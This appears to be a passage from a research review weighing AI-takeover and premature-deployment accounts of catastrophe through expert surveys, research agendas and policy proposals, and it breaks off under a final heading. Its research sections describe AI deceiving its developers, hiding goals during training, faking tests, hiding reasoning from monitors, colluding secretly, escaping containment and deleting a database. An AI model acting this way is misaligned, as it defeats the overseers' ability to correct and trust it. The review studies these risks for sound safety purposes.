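The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Medians this similar can occur when experts disagree strongly, as well as when they have no strong opinions. For example, if five people consider five scenarios, and each gives 60% to a different favourite and 10% to each of the rest, every scenario has a median of 10%.

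The actual answers partly fit this pattern. About 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario a probability of 5% or less, while every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Yet most respondents were not very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Medians also can't be added to get a combined estimate. Those for the three scenarios of misaligned AI add up to 37.5% at most, but the median respondent gave the three a combined 50%. Respondents in 2020 therefore considered misaligned AI taking control the most likely kind of catastrophe, with the other half of the risk spread over war, misuse and "other". Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for a sudden takeover. Some of them may have done so only because they came to think that another disaster would happen first.

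There is little basis for counting the 20% for "other" as support for the premature-deployment account. Most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" had never appeared in public. The survey's definition of catastrophe also included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Someone who feared that people would use AI too little could therefore also have chosen "other".

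### Tools, agents and a breakdown of trust

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreements about this risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the study.

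Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 51% expected such a drive and 35% thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI. The clusters overlapped on one point, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

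Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them.

The evidence for that explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People may also read about safety because they are already worried. Field gave respondents short passages to read, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, and their opinions barely changed. Reading a few pages is a weak test, but the passages did include some of the arguments that sceptics had supposedly missed.

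The two clusters do not closely match the takeover and premature deployment accounts. Someone who fears premature deployment can agree that AI is a tool without goals but deny that people can always switch it off, because hospitals or banks may depend on it. One respondent who doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI still warned against using them for unsuitable tasks, such as directly controlling a vehicle. Another thought the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, when it could come from slow harms to society that accumulate.

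*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), written for the research organisation FAR AI, reports on 17 interviews with safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common story of catastrophe was takeover by misaligned AI, which seven people accepted to some degree and two explicitly rejected. The other eight did not necessarily disagree, because the subject did not come up in the same way in every interview.

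Alex Turner, one of the two who objected, argued that language models usually do what people mean, unlike the genies in earlier warnings, which took requests literally. Turner thought that if an AI did take over, it would be because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality at about 5%. The takeover Belrose could imagine was by a military AI, which would already have access to weapons and so would not have to gain power from nothing.

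Gillian Hadfield's story comes closest to the premature-deployment account. In it, people build AI into banking, law and other institutions before it can reliably follow social and legal rules. They then stop trusting those institutions, as depositors do in a bank run. The economy collapses, and recovery is slow because nobody knows how to rebuild trust. The story requires neither a superintelligence nor a plan to seize power, and it includes a reason why the damage would last, which most stories of accidents lack.

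McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, so the seven-to-two split is weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole. All of them already took existential risk from AI seriously. None came from MIRI, whose staff were unavailable and would probably have added to the support for the takeover account.

### Where safety leaders would put more resources

By 2026 some people who work on these risks wanted to shift effort away from misaligned AI. In February the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war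 after a collapse of civilisation.

Respondents then rated how much the community working on existential risk should change its effort on each danger, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less effort, equivalent to eight more people choosing "less" than "more".

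The average also combines two groups with different views. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

These answers are about where extra effort would help most, not which danger is most likely. One respondent, for instance, wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it.

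Critics found the question ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one danger means less for another. If ten people with a growing budget in mind answer +1 and ten with a fixed budget in mind answer −1, the average is zero, even if all 20 would spend the next pound the same way.

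The critics also objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and had recommended memos before the meeting that argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. One critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser accepted that the group was selective, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent. Neither side could say how much the reading list had changed the results.

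Attendees could also name up to three fields that deserved significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to compare approaches to technical research on AI reliability and security, and ranked them by importance multiplied by tractability. Forecasting AI capabilities came top, and six of the ten most promising approaches involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Research on interactions between AI agents also ranked highly. Such work could reduce either danger, so its high ranking doesn't show that the specialists favored one account.

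### Broader panels and smaller disasters

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues) is the most direct comparison of routes published in 2026. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

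| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current practice continues | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads to the release of unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

The similar figures in the last two rows do not show that experts consider takeover and premature deployment equally likely. The estimate for competition has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 21.6%, so a difference of less than one percentage point is too small to rank the two. The figures also come from different groups of experts, since each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about.

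The table's rows also don't correspond neatly to the two accounts. Competition could rush a company into releasing a faulty hospital system or into building a misaligned superintelligence. One expert's example of an AI pursuing its own goals was a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database, which is the kind of accident the premature-deployment account predicts. The top category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and simple system failure, so it could fit either account or neither.

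The list also puts premature deployment at a disadvantage by splitting it across several entries. Besides competition, there are separate entries for unreliable systems, overreliance, failures among interacting agents and weak regulation. Their probabilities can't simply be added together, because one disaster could involve all of them. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks. If the 18 risks that experts put at 10% or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%, but nobody asked the experts to defend that figure.

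The results also depend on the study's broad definition of catastrophe, which includes both a financial loss of $100 billion and human extinction. The experts may have been unusually worried, since many volunteered and all of them rated their own specialities. In earlier forecasting research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records did.

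Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of prediction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. When they explained how it might happen, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people's deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

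This is the best survey evidence for the premature-deployment account, because errors in infrastructure are close to its central case. But an event that kills 50 people is far smaller than a catastrophe in the sense used here. The median expert gave a 2% chance of one that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The higher estimate for rapid progress is consistent with the takeover account, in which more capable AI is more dangerous, and also with the view that institutions need time to adapt, which is the reason the forecasters gave.

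Few AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of 4,260 researchers who had recently published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, about 3% gave answers concerning existential risk and another 4% alignment and control. Nearly 25% mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use of AI.

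Without malicious use, the remaining categories total at most 16%, and even some of those answers referred to AI "in the wrong hands". However, the researchers classified as malicious use a reply from someone who feared how people would deploy much more "stupid" AI, not a rogue superintelligence, which is close to Marcus's position. The question also did not mention catastrophe, so people who named job losses or false news were not saying that these were more likely than takeover to kill millions.

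### No survey offers a clean choice

None of these studies let respondents choose between takeover and premature deployment as this debate defines them.

| Study | Nearest option to takeover | Nearest option to premature deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control | Only "other" |
| Field | AI will develop a drive to preserve itself | People cannot always switch AI off |
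| Summit attendees, 2026 | Misaligned AI takeover | None in the reported results |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI pursuing its own goals | Several overlapping risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | None among the leading causes | Errors in critical infrastructure |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Existential risk, or alignment and control | Mistaken, excessive or uncritical use |

Nobody can therefore say what proportion of experts hold the premature-deployment account. Its absence from the 2020 results doesn't show that experts reject it, nor does the small number of AI researchers who worry most about extinction show that they endorse it. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together worried and sceptical groups, and the gap between them showed that the choice of sample can change the apparent answer as much as the wording of the question.

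The results suggest that the size of the disaster affects which route people name. Safety researchers who were asked to assume an existential catastrophe assigned half the probability to misaligned AI, while forecasters who considered an event with 50 deaths thought first of faulty infrastructure and cyberattacks. The surveys are six years apart and sampled different people, so the comparison is only weak evidence. Someone could consistently expect premature deployment to cause the first serious AI disaster and a takeover to cause the worst one.

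## What research each account puts first

Research can help prevent a catastrophe by interrupting one of the steps that lead to it, and the two accounts describe different steps. People who fear a takeover have most reason to study how AI acquires goals and how to detect bad ones, while those who fear premature deployment have most reason to study how systems fail in use and how to withdraw them once people depend on them.

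### Supervising AI that is smarter than its supervisors

In the takeover account, the most valuable methods are those that would still work on an AI more capable than the people in charge of it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, explains why in the November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger considers most current language models fairly well aligned. People can still read a record of what a model did, find faults and correct them. A smarter AI might do work too complicated for them to follow, with faults too subtle for them to notice. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise such work anyway, usually with help from other AIs.

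Hubinger also wants a science of how AIs form goals. In early 2024 he described three ways training might produce a misaligned AI and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| How misalignment might arise | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict enormous amounts of text | 5–10% | 1–5%, because prediction alone has not produced an AI with goals |
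| Further training that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Heavy training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods | 20–25% | Still the greatest worry, and developers have done little of it so far |

An AI chief executive illustrates the last row. Training an AI to run a business profitably for years rewards it for gathering money and influence. If the AI acquired a goal of its own during training, it would have reason to behave well so that nobody changed that goal. Its good scores would then be no evidence of what it wanted, and training would stop correcting the goal.

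*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) shows how researchers can study hidden goals before they arise naturally. Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents describing the habits of an AI that panders to its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They then trained the model to show some of these habits, and it began to show the others too. Because they had planted the goal themselves, they could check whether a method for finding hidden goals worked. Hubinger hopes developers could use the same effect to spread good traits, by describing a trustworthy AI in detail and training the traits that are easy to check, so that the model picks up the rest. This may not work on an AI that is already trying to mislead its developers.

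Resolution, a new non-profit that Irving co-founded, relies more on theory. According to Reed, it combines small experiments with mathematical models of the problems that appear once an AI surpasses its supervisors. Its work could be useful without a complete proof of safety. For example, if its researchers showed that an obstacle causes one family of training methods to fail but not another, companies would know which to abandon. Irving expects AI to speed up this work considerably, since a model can propose a conjecture, look for counterexamples and check a proof.

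If AI does alignment research, people need to know whether they can trust the results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AIs doing this research may make mistakes unlike human ones and offer arguments that people cannot evaluate. Copies with the same training may also share their mistakes (a common-mode failure), so agreement among a thousand of them would be much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people. People could try to judge the AI instead of its research, much as passengers rely on a pilot's licence. But that would require a way to detect hidden goals, which is one of the things the research was meant to provide.

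### Studying systems that people already use

For the premature-deployment account, the basic measurement is how often a system fails in real use. Tests before release are usually too small to measure this. Suppose, for illustration, that a system fails once in a million uses. Testers would need about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, but if people used the system a billion times a day, it would fail about a thousand times daily. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes the general point that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale.

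AI companies hold nearly all the records of real use, which are large enough to reveal rare failures. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects what researchers study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability with help from an OpenAI model and sorted them by subject. The companies increasingly studied alignment and testing, which mostly happen before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered high-stakes topics such as medical and financial uses, persuasion or false information.

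Those percentages are rough, since keyword searches of titles and abstracts miss some relevant work, and the study ended before agents spread rapidly later in 2025. But the obstacle Strauss and colleagues describe is real. A business that connects a model to its own product may not have the safeguards that come with the developer's chatbot, and researchers have published almost nothing on how many businesses add their own safeguards. Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered users of the company's app but not its business customers.

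Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers structured access to logs of what deployed systems do, with some legal protection for companies that cooperate. Researchers with logs from many hospitals could check whether the same wrong advice appeared at every hospital after an update.

Other parts of this agenda need no access to the model. A hospital could run a simulation in which it inserts errors into an AI's advice and counts how many its doctors catch. A bank could switch off its AI for a day each quarter to learn which tasks its staff can still do. Investigators could ask why nobody noticed an incident sooner, as well as why the model misbehaved. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the delays lasted weeks or months.

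Großmann goes further and argues that achieving alignment would not be enough, because aligned systems can still do harm together through competition and feedback. In a 2026 experiment that Großmann cites, groups of agents became better at achieving their goals while becoming less aligned. Großmann also doubts that anyone can prove an advanced AI aligned. Even simple properties of some neural networks are very hard to verify, and no general procedure can verify all sufficiently powerful programs. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a proof for one carefully designed system. They are a good reason to keep monitoring systems after release, even those that did well beforehand.

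### The same tools for different purposes

Much research serves both agendas, though a method that is good enough for one may be useless for the other.

| Research | Purpose if the danger is takeover | Purpose if the danger is premature deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, the study of how models work internally | Find a goal that an AI is hiding | Explain a mistake and predict where it will recur |
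| Evaluations | Learn what an AI would do if it could get away with it | Estimate how often it fails, and how badly |
| Monitoring | Catch an AI that is trying to avoid notice | Spot ordinary errors in time to limit the damage |
| Studies of groups of agents | Detect secret cooperation | Find errors that many agents share |

Hubinger gives interpretability high priority because a more capable AI may get better at pretending to behave well in tests, but not necessarily at avoiding the thought that it is pretending. Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) calls interpretability neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. Barak's position is sensible for a hospital, since a reliable failure rate is useful even if nobody can explain the failures, but it is harder to defend when the AI recognises that it is being measured.

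The two accounts differ in the same way on evaluations. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often on such tests. A regulator who wants to know a product's failure rate could respond with more realistic tests, but someone who fears takeover has to worry that a future AI would recognise those too.

The two purposes can also conflict. When developers train a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning, they may teach it to hide misbehaviour from the monitor. A company that wants a better-behaved product next month might accept that risk, but it could lose one of its few ways to catch a deceptive AI later. *Hot Mess* favours prioritising research on reward hacking, which belongs to both agendas because reward hacking makes products worse now and may teach AI to deceive.

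### "Orthodox" and "Reform" alignment

The argument over research priorities predates most of these projects. In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending a year at OpenAI, published *Reform AI Alignment*. It divided people who worry about AI into two camps, named half in jest after branches of Judaism. The "Orthodox" camp followed Yudkowsky and MIRI, and Aaronson leaned towards the "Reform" camp. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, defended the Orthodox side in the comments. He called four of Aaronson's eight contrasts lopsided but basically right, and the other four unfair mischaracterisations.

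| Subject | Orthodox view, according to Aaronson | Reform view | Kokotajlo's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the outcome | The actions of a few elite engineers | Almost everything, including a war over Taiwan | Basically right. Other dangers are smaller, and about 1,000 engineers need to do a good job |
| The public | Most people cannot understand the issue | Winning broad support is close to a moral duty | Basically right. Convince the experts and the public will follow |
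| The main danger | A misaligned AI that deceives people | At least as much, people who use AI as a weapon | Basically right. Weaponised AI may come only about a year earlier |
| Research on existing systems | Of limited interest | One of the only ways to get feedback | Basically right. Useful feedback is very hard to get |
| Speed | An AI could turn dangerous within hours or days | A slow disaster, visible decades ahead | Unfair. Even Yudkowsky has often mentioned periods such as six months |
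| A drastic "pivotal act" to stop anyone building misaligned AI | A frequent topic | It might cause the disaster | Unfair. The Orthodox worry about that too |
| Mainstream science | Too slow, so reject its norms | Get it on board | Unfair. The Orthodox would love its help but doubt it will change in time |
| The power of intelligence | Enough to commandeer whatever an AI needs | An AI would need electricity, machines and probably human allies | Unfair. It would need them, but could get them fairly easily |

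The row on existing systems matters most for choosing research. Kokotajlo agreed that feedback was scarce but thought this was a reason for pessimism, because people have a terrible record of solving problems without it. He asked how the faults of DALL-E, an image generator, could teach anyone to align an AI that might be deceiving them. Aaronson answered that researchers had already learned a good deal from current models. For instance, a little extra training suppressed misbehaviour surprisingly well, and researchers could look inside a language model trained to lie and find something like its true beliefs. This answered Kokotajlo's question only partly at best, because none of those models was trying to fool its makers.

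"Reform" differs from the premature-deployment account because Aaronson's main alternative to takeover was malicious people. The closest match to premature deployment came from a reader, who suggested adding that a weak AI with too much unsupervised power can do a lot of damage. Other readers thought the labels encouraged tribalism and did not match how people's views combined. One scored themselves as Reform on five questions, Orthodox on two and neither on the question about existing systems.

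Events since then have supported each side on different points. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, Aaronson predicted that AI would deceive people clumsily before it could do so well. He described a model that was asked to hide special treatment of the number five in a program, but revealed it by calling the condition "not five". The deceptions of 2026 were far more elaborate, but people still discovered them, which fits his prediction. Kokotajlo's expectations about speed look better than Aaronson's. Aaronson had proposed counting a year or less as fast and a decade or more as slow, and said he was firmly outside the fast camp. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic makes it hard to assume a decade.

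By September 2026, Aaronson had concluded that Yudkowsky was right about what civilisation's greatest challenge would be, and that he himself had been wrong (Aaronson 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). He pointed to agents that had broken out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and to AI that was solving famous problems in mathematics. He urged mathematicians to move into alignment, as some had begun to. Aaronson had changed his mind about how much AI matters, but he still held that research needs feedback from experiments or a clear theory. By then, AI systems provided far more experimental feedback than DALL-E had.

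### Whether lessons from present AI will carry over

Kokotajlo's question about DALL-E has become the central dispute about alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that alignment must carry over to a situation no earlier experiment can reproduce, in which the AI is able to kill everyone. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay that quotes them, accepts that an AI with a 10% chance of success might strike early because it feared stronger rivals, and that its attempt would serve as a warning. But an AI that knew it would almost certainly win would still be in a situation nobody had tested.

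Irving has seen a small case of good behaviour failing to carry over to a new task. Around 2022, a DeepMind project called Sparrow trained a model to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team then taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horribly racist poems. The team could read the poems and correct the training. If an AI's behaviour changed in the same way once it surpassed human ability, people might not get a chance to correct it.

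*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, an essay from March 2026, adds that experiments themselves may become unreliable, because an AI, unlike the chemicals a chemist studies, could be aware of the experiment and fake the results. The essay therefore separates making today's products do roughly what people ask from making superintelligence safe, and accuses AI companies of letting progress on the first be mistaken for progress on the second.

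Two other researchers have become more hopeful because they watched models pick up a working grasp of human values from text, which many experts had once doubted was possible. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more guarded and says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet.

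Optimists also argue that alignment could proceed in small steps rather than one great leap. Each generation of AI could align a successor only slightly more capable than itself, and oversight effort would grow along with AI's abilities. This plan is reasonable, but small risks accumulate over many steps. If each handover had a 1% chance of losing the original goals, the chance of losing them at least once in 50 handovers would be about 39%. The plan therefore needs either very reliable steps or a way to notice and undo a bad one.

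It also needs models that will report on each other. In March 2026, Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* described the absence of significant scheming or collusion as perhaps the best news so far, because it let developers use models to monitor models. Within months, OpenAI's agents were secretly cooperating in the Hugging Face case. Some refused to take part, so the method could still work, but Barak's claim now needs qualification.

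Aaronson's argument for studying present systems does not depend on optimism. He told Filan that a science needs either experiments or a clear mathematical theory, because researchers need an outside check to find out when they are wrong. For decades alignment had neither. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about the evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They were defending their own work in AI against people who say it will destroy the world, but the complaint has some force, because if no present experiment bears on superintelligence, none can correct a mistaken theory of it.

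Some lessons from aligning language models are more likely than others to apply to different kinds of AI. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* considers what would happen if the first dangerous AI were not a language model. Research on reading a model's written reasoning might then be useless, since that AI might not write any. But well-aligned language models could still help people train and supervise it.

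Researchers can also test transfer on a smaller scale by predicting how the next model will behave and then checking. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) addresses such predictions for traits like disagreeing with experts for good reason or admitting to withholding information. If these predictions regularly failed from one generation to the next, nobody should trust them across a much larger gap. Success would be modest evidence for transfer, though none of that evidence would come from an AI that could succeed at a takeover.

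A funder could think that lessons from present models probably won't carry over and still prefer experiments on today's AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project on present models would remove 4% of the takeover risk if its lessons carry over and nothing if they don't, while a theoretical project would remove 1% either way. The project on present models is the better choice if the chance that its lessons carry over is above 25%.

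### How to divide a research budget

The same kind of arithmetic applies to the choice between the two accounts. Suppose that premature deployment carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that one unit of research, perhaps a hundred people working for a year, cuts that risk by a tenth, or 0.5 percentage points. Suppose also that takeover is harder to prevent, so a unit cuts its risk by only 2%. The risk of takeover would then have to be 25% for a unit to reduce it by as much, since 2% of 25% is also 0.5 points.

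If the two catastrophes were equally bad, someone who put the chance of takeover at 10% should therefore begin with research on deployment, even though they considered takeover twice as likely. If takeover were sufficiently worse, they should begin with research on takeover instead.

| How bad a takeover would be, compared with a deployment catastrophe | Takeover risk at which the two units do equal good |
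|---|---|
| Equally bad | 25% |
| Twice as bad | 12.5% |
| 10 times as bad | 2.5% |
| 100 times as bad | 0.25% |
| 8,000 times as bad (eight billion deaths against one million) | About 0.003% |

The size of the budget also matters, because each further unit of research on a risk reduces it by less. Suppose that takeover stays at 10%, the severities are equal, and each unit removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk it targets. The first unit of deployment research then saves 0.5 points, the ninth about 0.22 and the tenth about 0.19, while the first unit on takeover saves 0.2. With ten units to spend, nine should go to deployment and one to takeover. With a hundred, the best split is 24 to deployment and 76 to takeover. Two funders with identical beliefs but different budgets could therefore be right to have opposite priorities. If takeover were ten times as bad, the first 69 units should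 all go to preventing it.

Research that addresses both risks can reduce the total risk more than specialised research does, even if it is not the best way to reduce either one. If the risk from premature deployment is 5% and the risk from takeover is 25%, a unit of work on better evaluations might remove 6% of the deployment risk and 1.5% of the takeover risk. Those reductions are 0.3 and 0.375 percentage points, or 0.675 altogether, compared with 0.5 for a unit of either kind of specialised research.

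The 10% and the 2% would be the weakest numbers in any real calculation. People have argued at length about how likely takeover is, but nobody has measured how much a year of research reduces that likelihood. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that political will and large investments in safety could bring it down to 7%. Someone who believes MIRI's account of the difficulty would expect ordinary research to achieve much less. Even if the two agreed on today's risk, they could disagree about where the next researcher should work.

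### Whether one agenda starves the other

Supporters of each agenda accuse the other of diverting effort. In 2023, when chatbots were already widely used products, The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* criticised alignment researchers for focusing on superintelligence. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argues that work on current products draws people away from superintelligence alignment because it is profitable, gives quick results and is easier for funders to judge. It guesses that only a few dozen people in the world work on the main obstacles to safe superintelligence.

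Both complaints are partly about the training and testing that companies do before releasing models, which make up much of their safety effort. People who fear takeover object that this work is tied too closely to today's products. Strauss and colleagues object that it doesn't sufficiently reflect how customers use those products.

Conference papers show a similar concentration. Of the 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, an AI classifier judged 2,328 to be about AI safety. Interpretability accounted for 657 of these and alignment training for 457. Only 164 were about scalable oversight, 45 about the safety of groups of agents, 34 about scheming and deception, and nine about controlling models that might be misaligned. These counts don't show which account gets more attention overall, because the classifier used a separate category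 for work on reliability and truthfulness, which includes much of the deployment agenda.

The field has also been growing fast, so a new project on hospital chatbots need not take anyone away from the study of hidden goals. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. By one estimate, organisations that work on AI safety grew from the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. The staff figures leave out many academics and Chinese groups, and include some people who mostly do other things.

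Money may be a tighter constraint than people, at least outside the companies. The acknowledgements in 120 of the safety papers name Open Philanthropy as a funder, while the next most frequent philanthropic funder appears in ten. They don't show how large the grants were, but they suggest that one foundation's view of the risks has had an unusual influence on which independent work goes ahead.

Irving thinks the more serious imbalance is in where safety researchers work. He told Reed that AI companies already employ many of them, so one more adds less there than in a government or a non-profit, and that many should move. He has an interest in saying so, since Resolution is hiring. But the advice would suit either agenda, because outside researchers could test a company's claims about both hidden goals and failure rates if the company gave them access to its models and records.

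## What policies each account supports

Outside researchers mostly depend on AI companies' goodwill for access to models and records. A law can require companies to give that access, and can also stop them from building, using or selling a model. Policies can act at five points: when a developer trains a model, when its own staff use it, when the public gets it, when a sector such as medicine adopts it, and after it has caused harm. People who fear a takeover want policies to act early, because a sufficiently capable AI might escape control before it had any customers. Those who fear premature deployment care more about the later points, when AI gains most of its access to real-world systems.

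| Point of action | Typical policies | Support from the takeover account | Support from the premature-deployment account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Bans, licences, limits on capability | Strong, because the danger begins once the AI exists | Weak, because the harm depends on what the model can reach |
| Internal deployment | Risk assessments, waiting periods, inspectors inside the company | Strong, because AI that does research could shape its successors | Moderate, because staff can also grant access too early |
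| Public release | Testing, approval, recall | Moderate, because it may come too late | Strong, because millions of people may soon rely on the model |
| Use in a sector | Rules for hospitals, banks or vehicles | Weak, except where they keep AI away from weapons and infrastructure | Strong, because this is where failures do damage |
| Recovery after harm | Spare capacity, emergency plans, liability | Weak, because it helps only against AI that people can still defeat | Strong, because a faulty system does not resist repair |

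### Banning superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would act mainly at the first three points. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before deploying it publicly. In their summary, Sanders and Casar say the agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the rules could face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

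If the first serious failure may be the last, a regulator can't wait for a superintelligence to appear before acting. The bill therefore also covers six "precursor" traits, which it defines as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, inside a company or outside it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

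Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill's own sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers, another listed trait. If so, the bill would outlaw models that companies already have. Someone who thinks a takeover is close may consider that the bill's main merit. But the traits are a poor way to identify dangerous systems. Almost any capable chatbot can deceive people, if only in a bluffing game, and an AI that can break into computers can also find weaknesses for their owners to fix.

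Sanders's reasons don't all come from the takeover account. He told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl, which was an industrial accident. The requirement for approval before release would address that fear even without a ban on superintelligence.

Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. The skinny bill fits the takeover account better than the premature deployment account, because it targets the step that could let AI progress outpace human oversight and would not regulate systems such as hospital chatbots.

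A ban on automated AI research would need a careful definition, which the September bill lacks. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software. A ban on any AI help with AI research would therefore stop most programming at the company, while a ban on only fully automated research might take effect too late.

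METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, with AI probably responsible for most of the speed-up. This removes a good reason some policy analysts once had for postponing these policies. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that officials should spend most of their time on more urgent harms, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician. Limited time and money may still be a reason to put present harms first.

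### Slowing down without stopping

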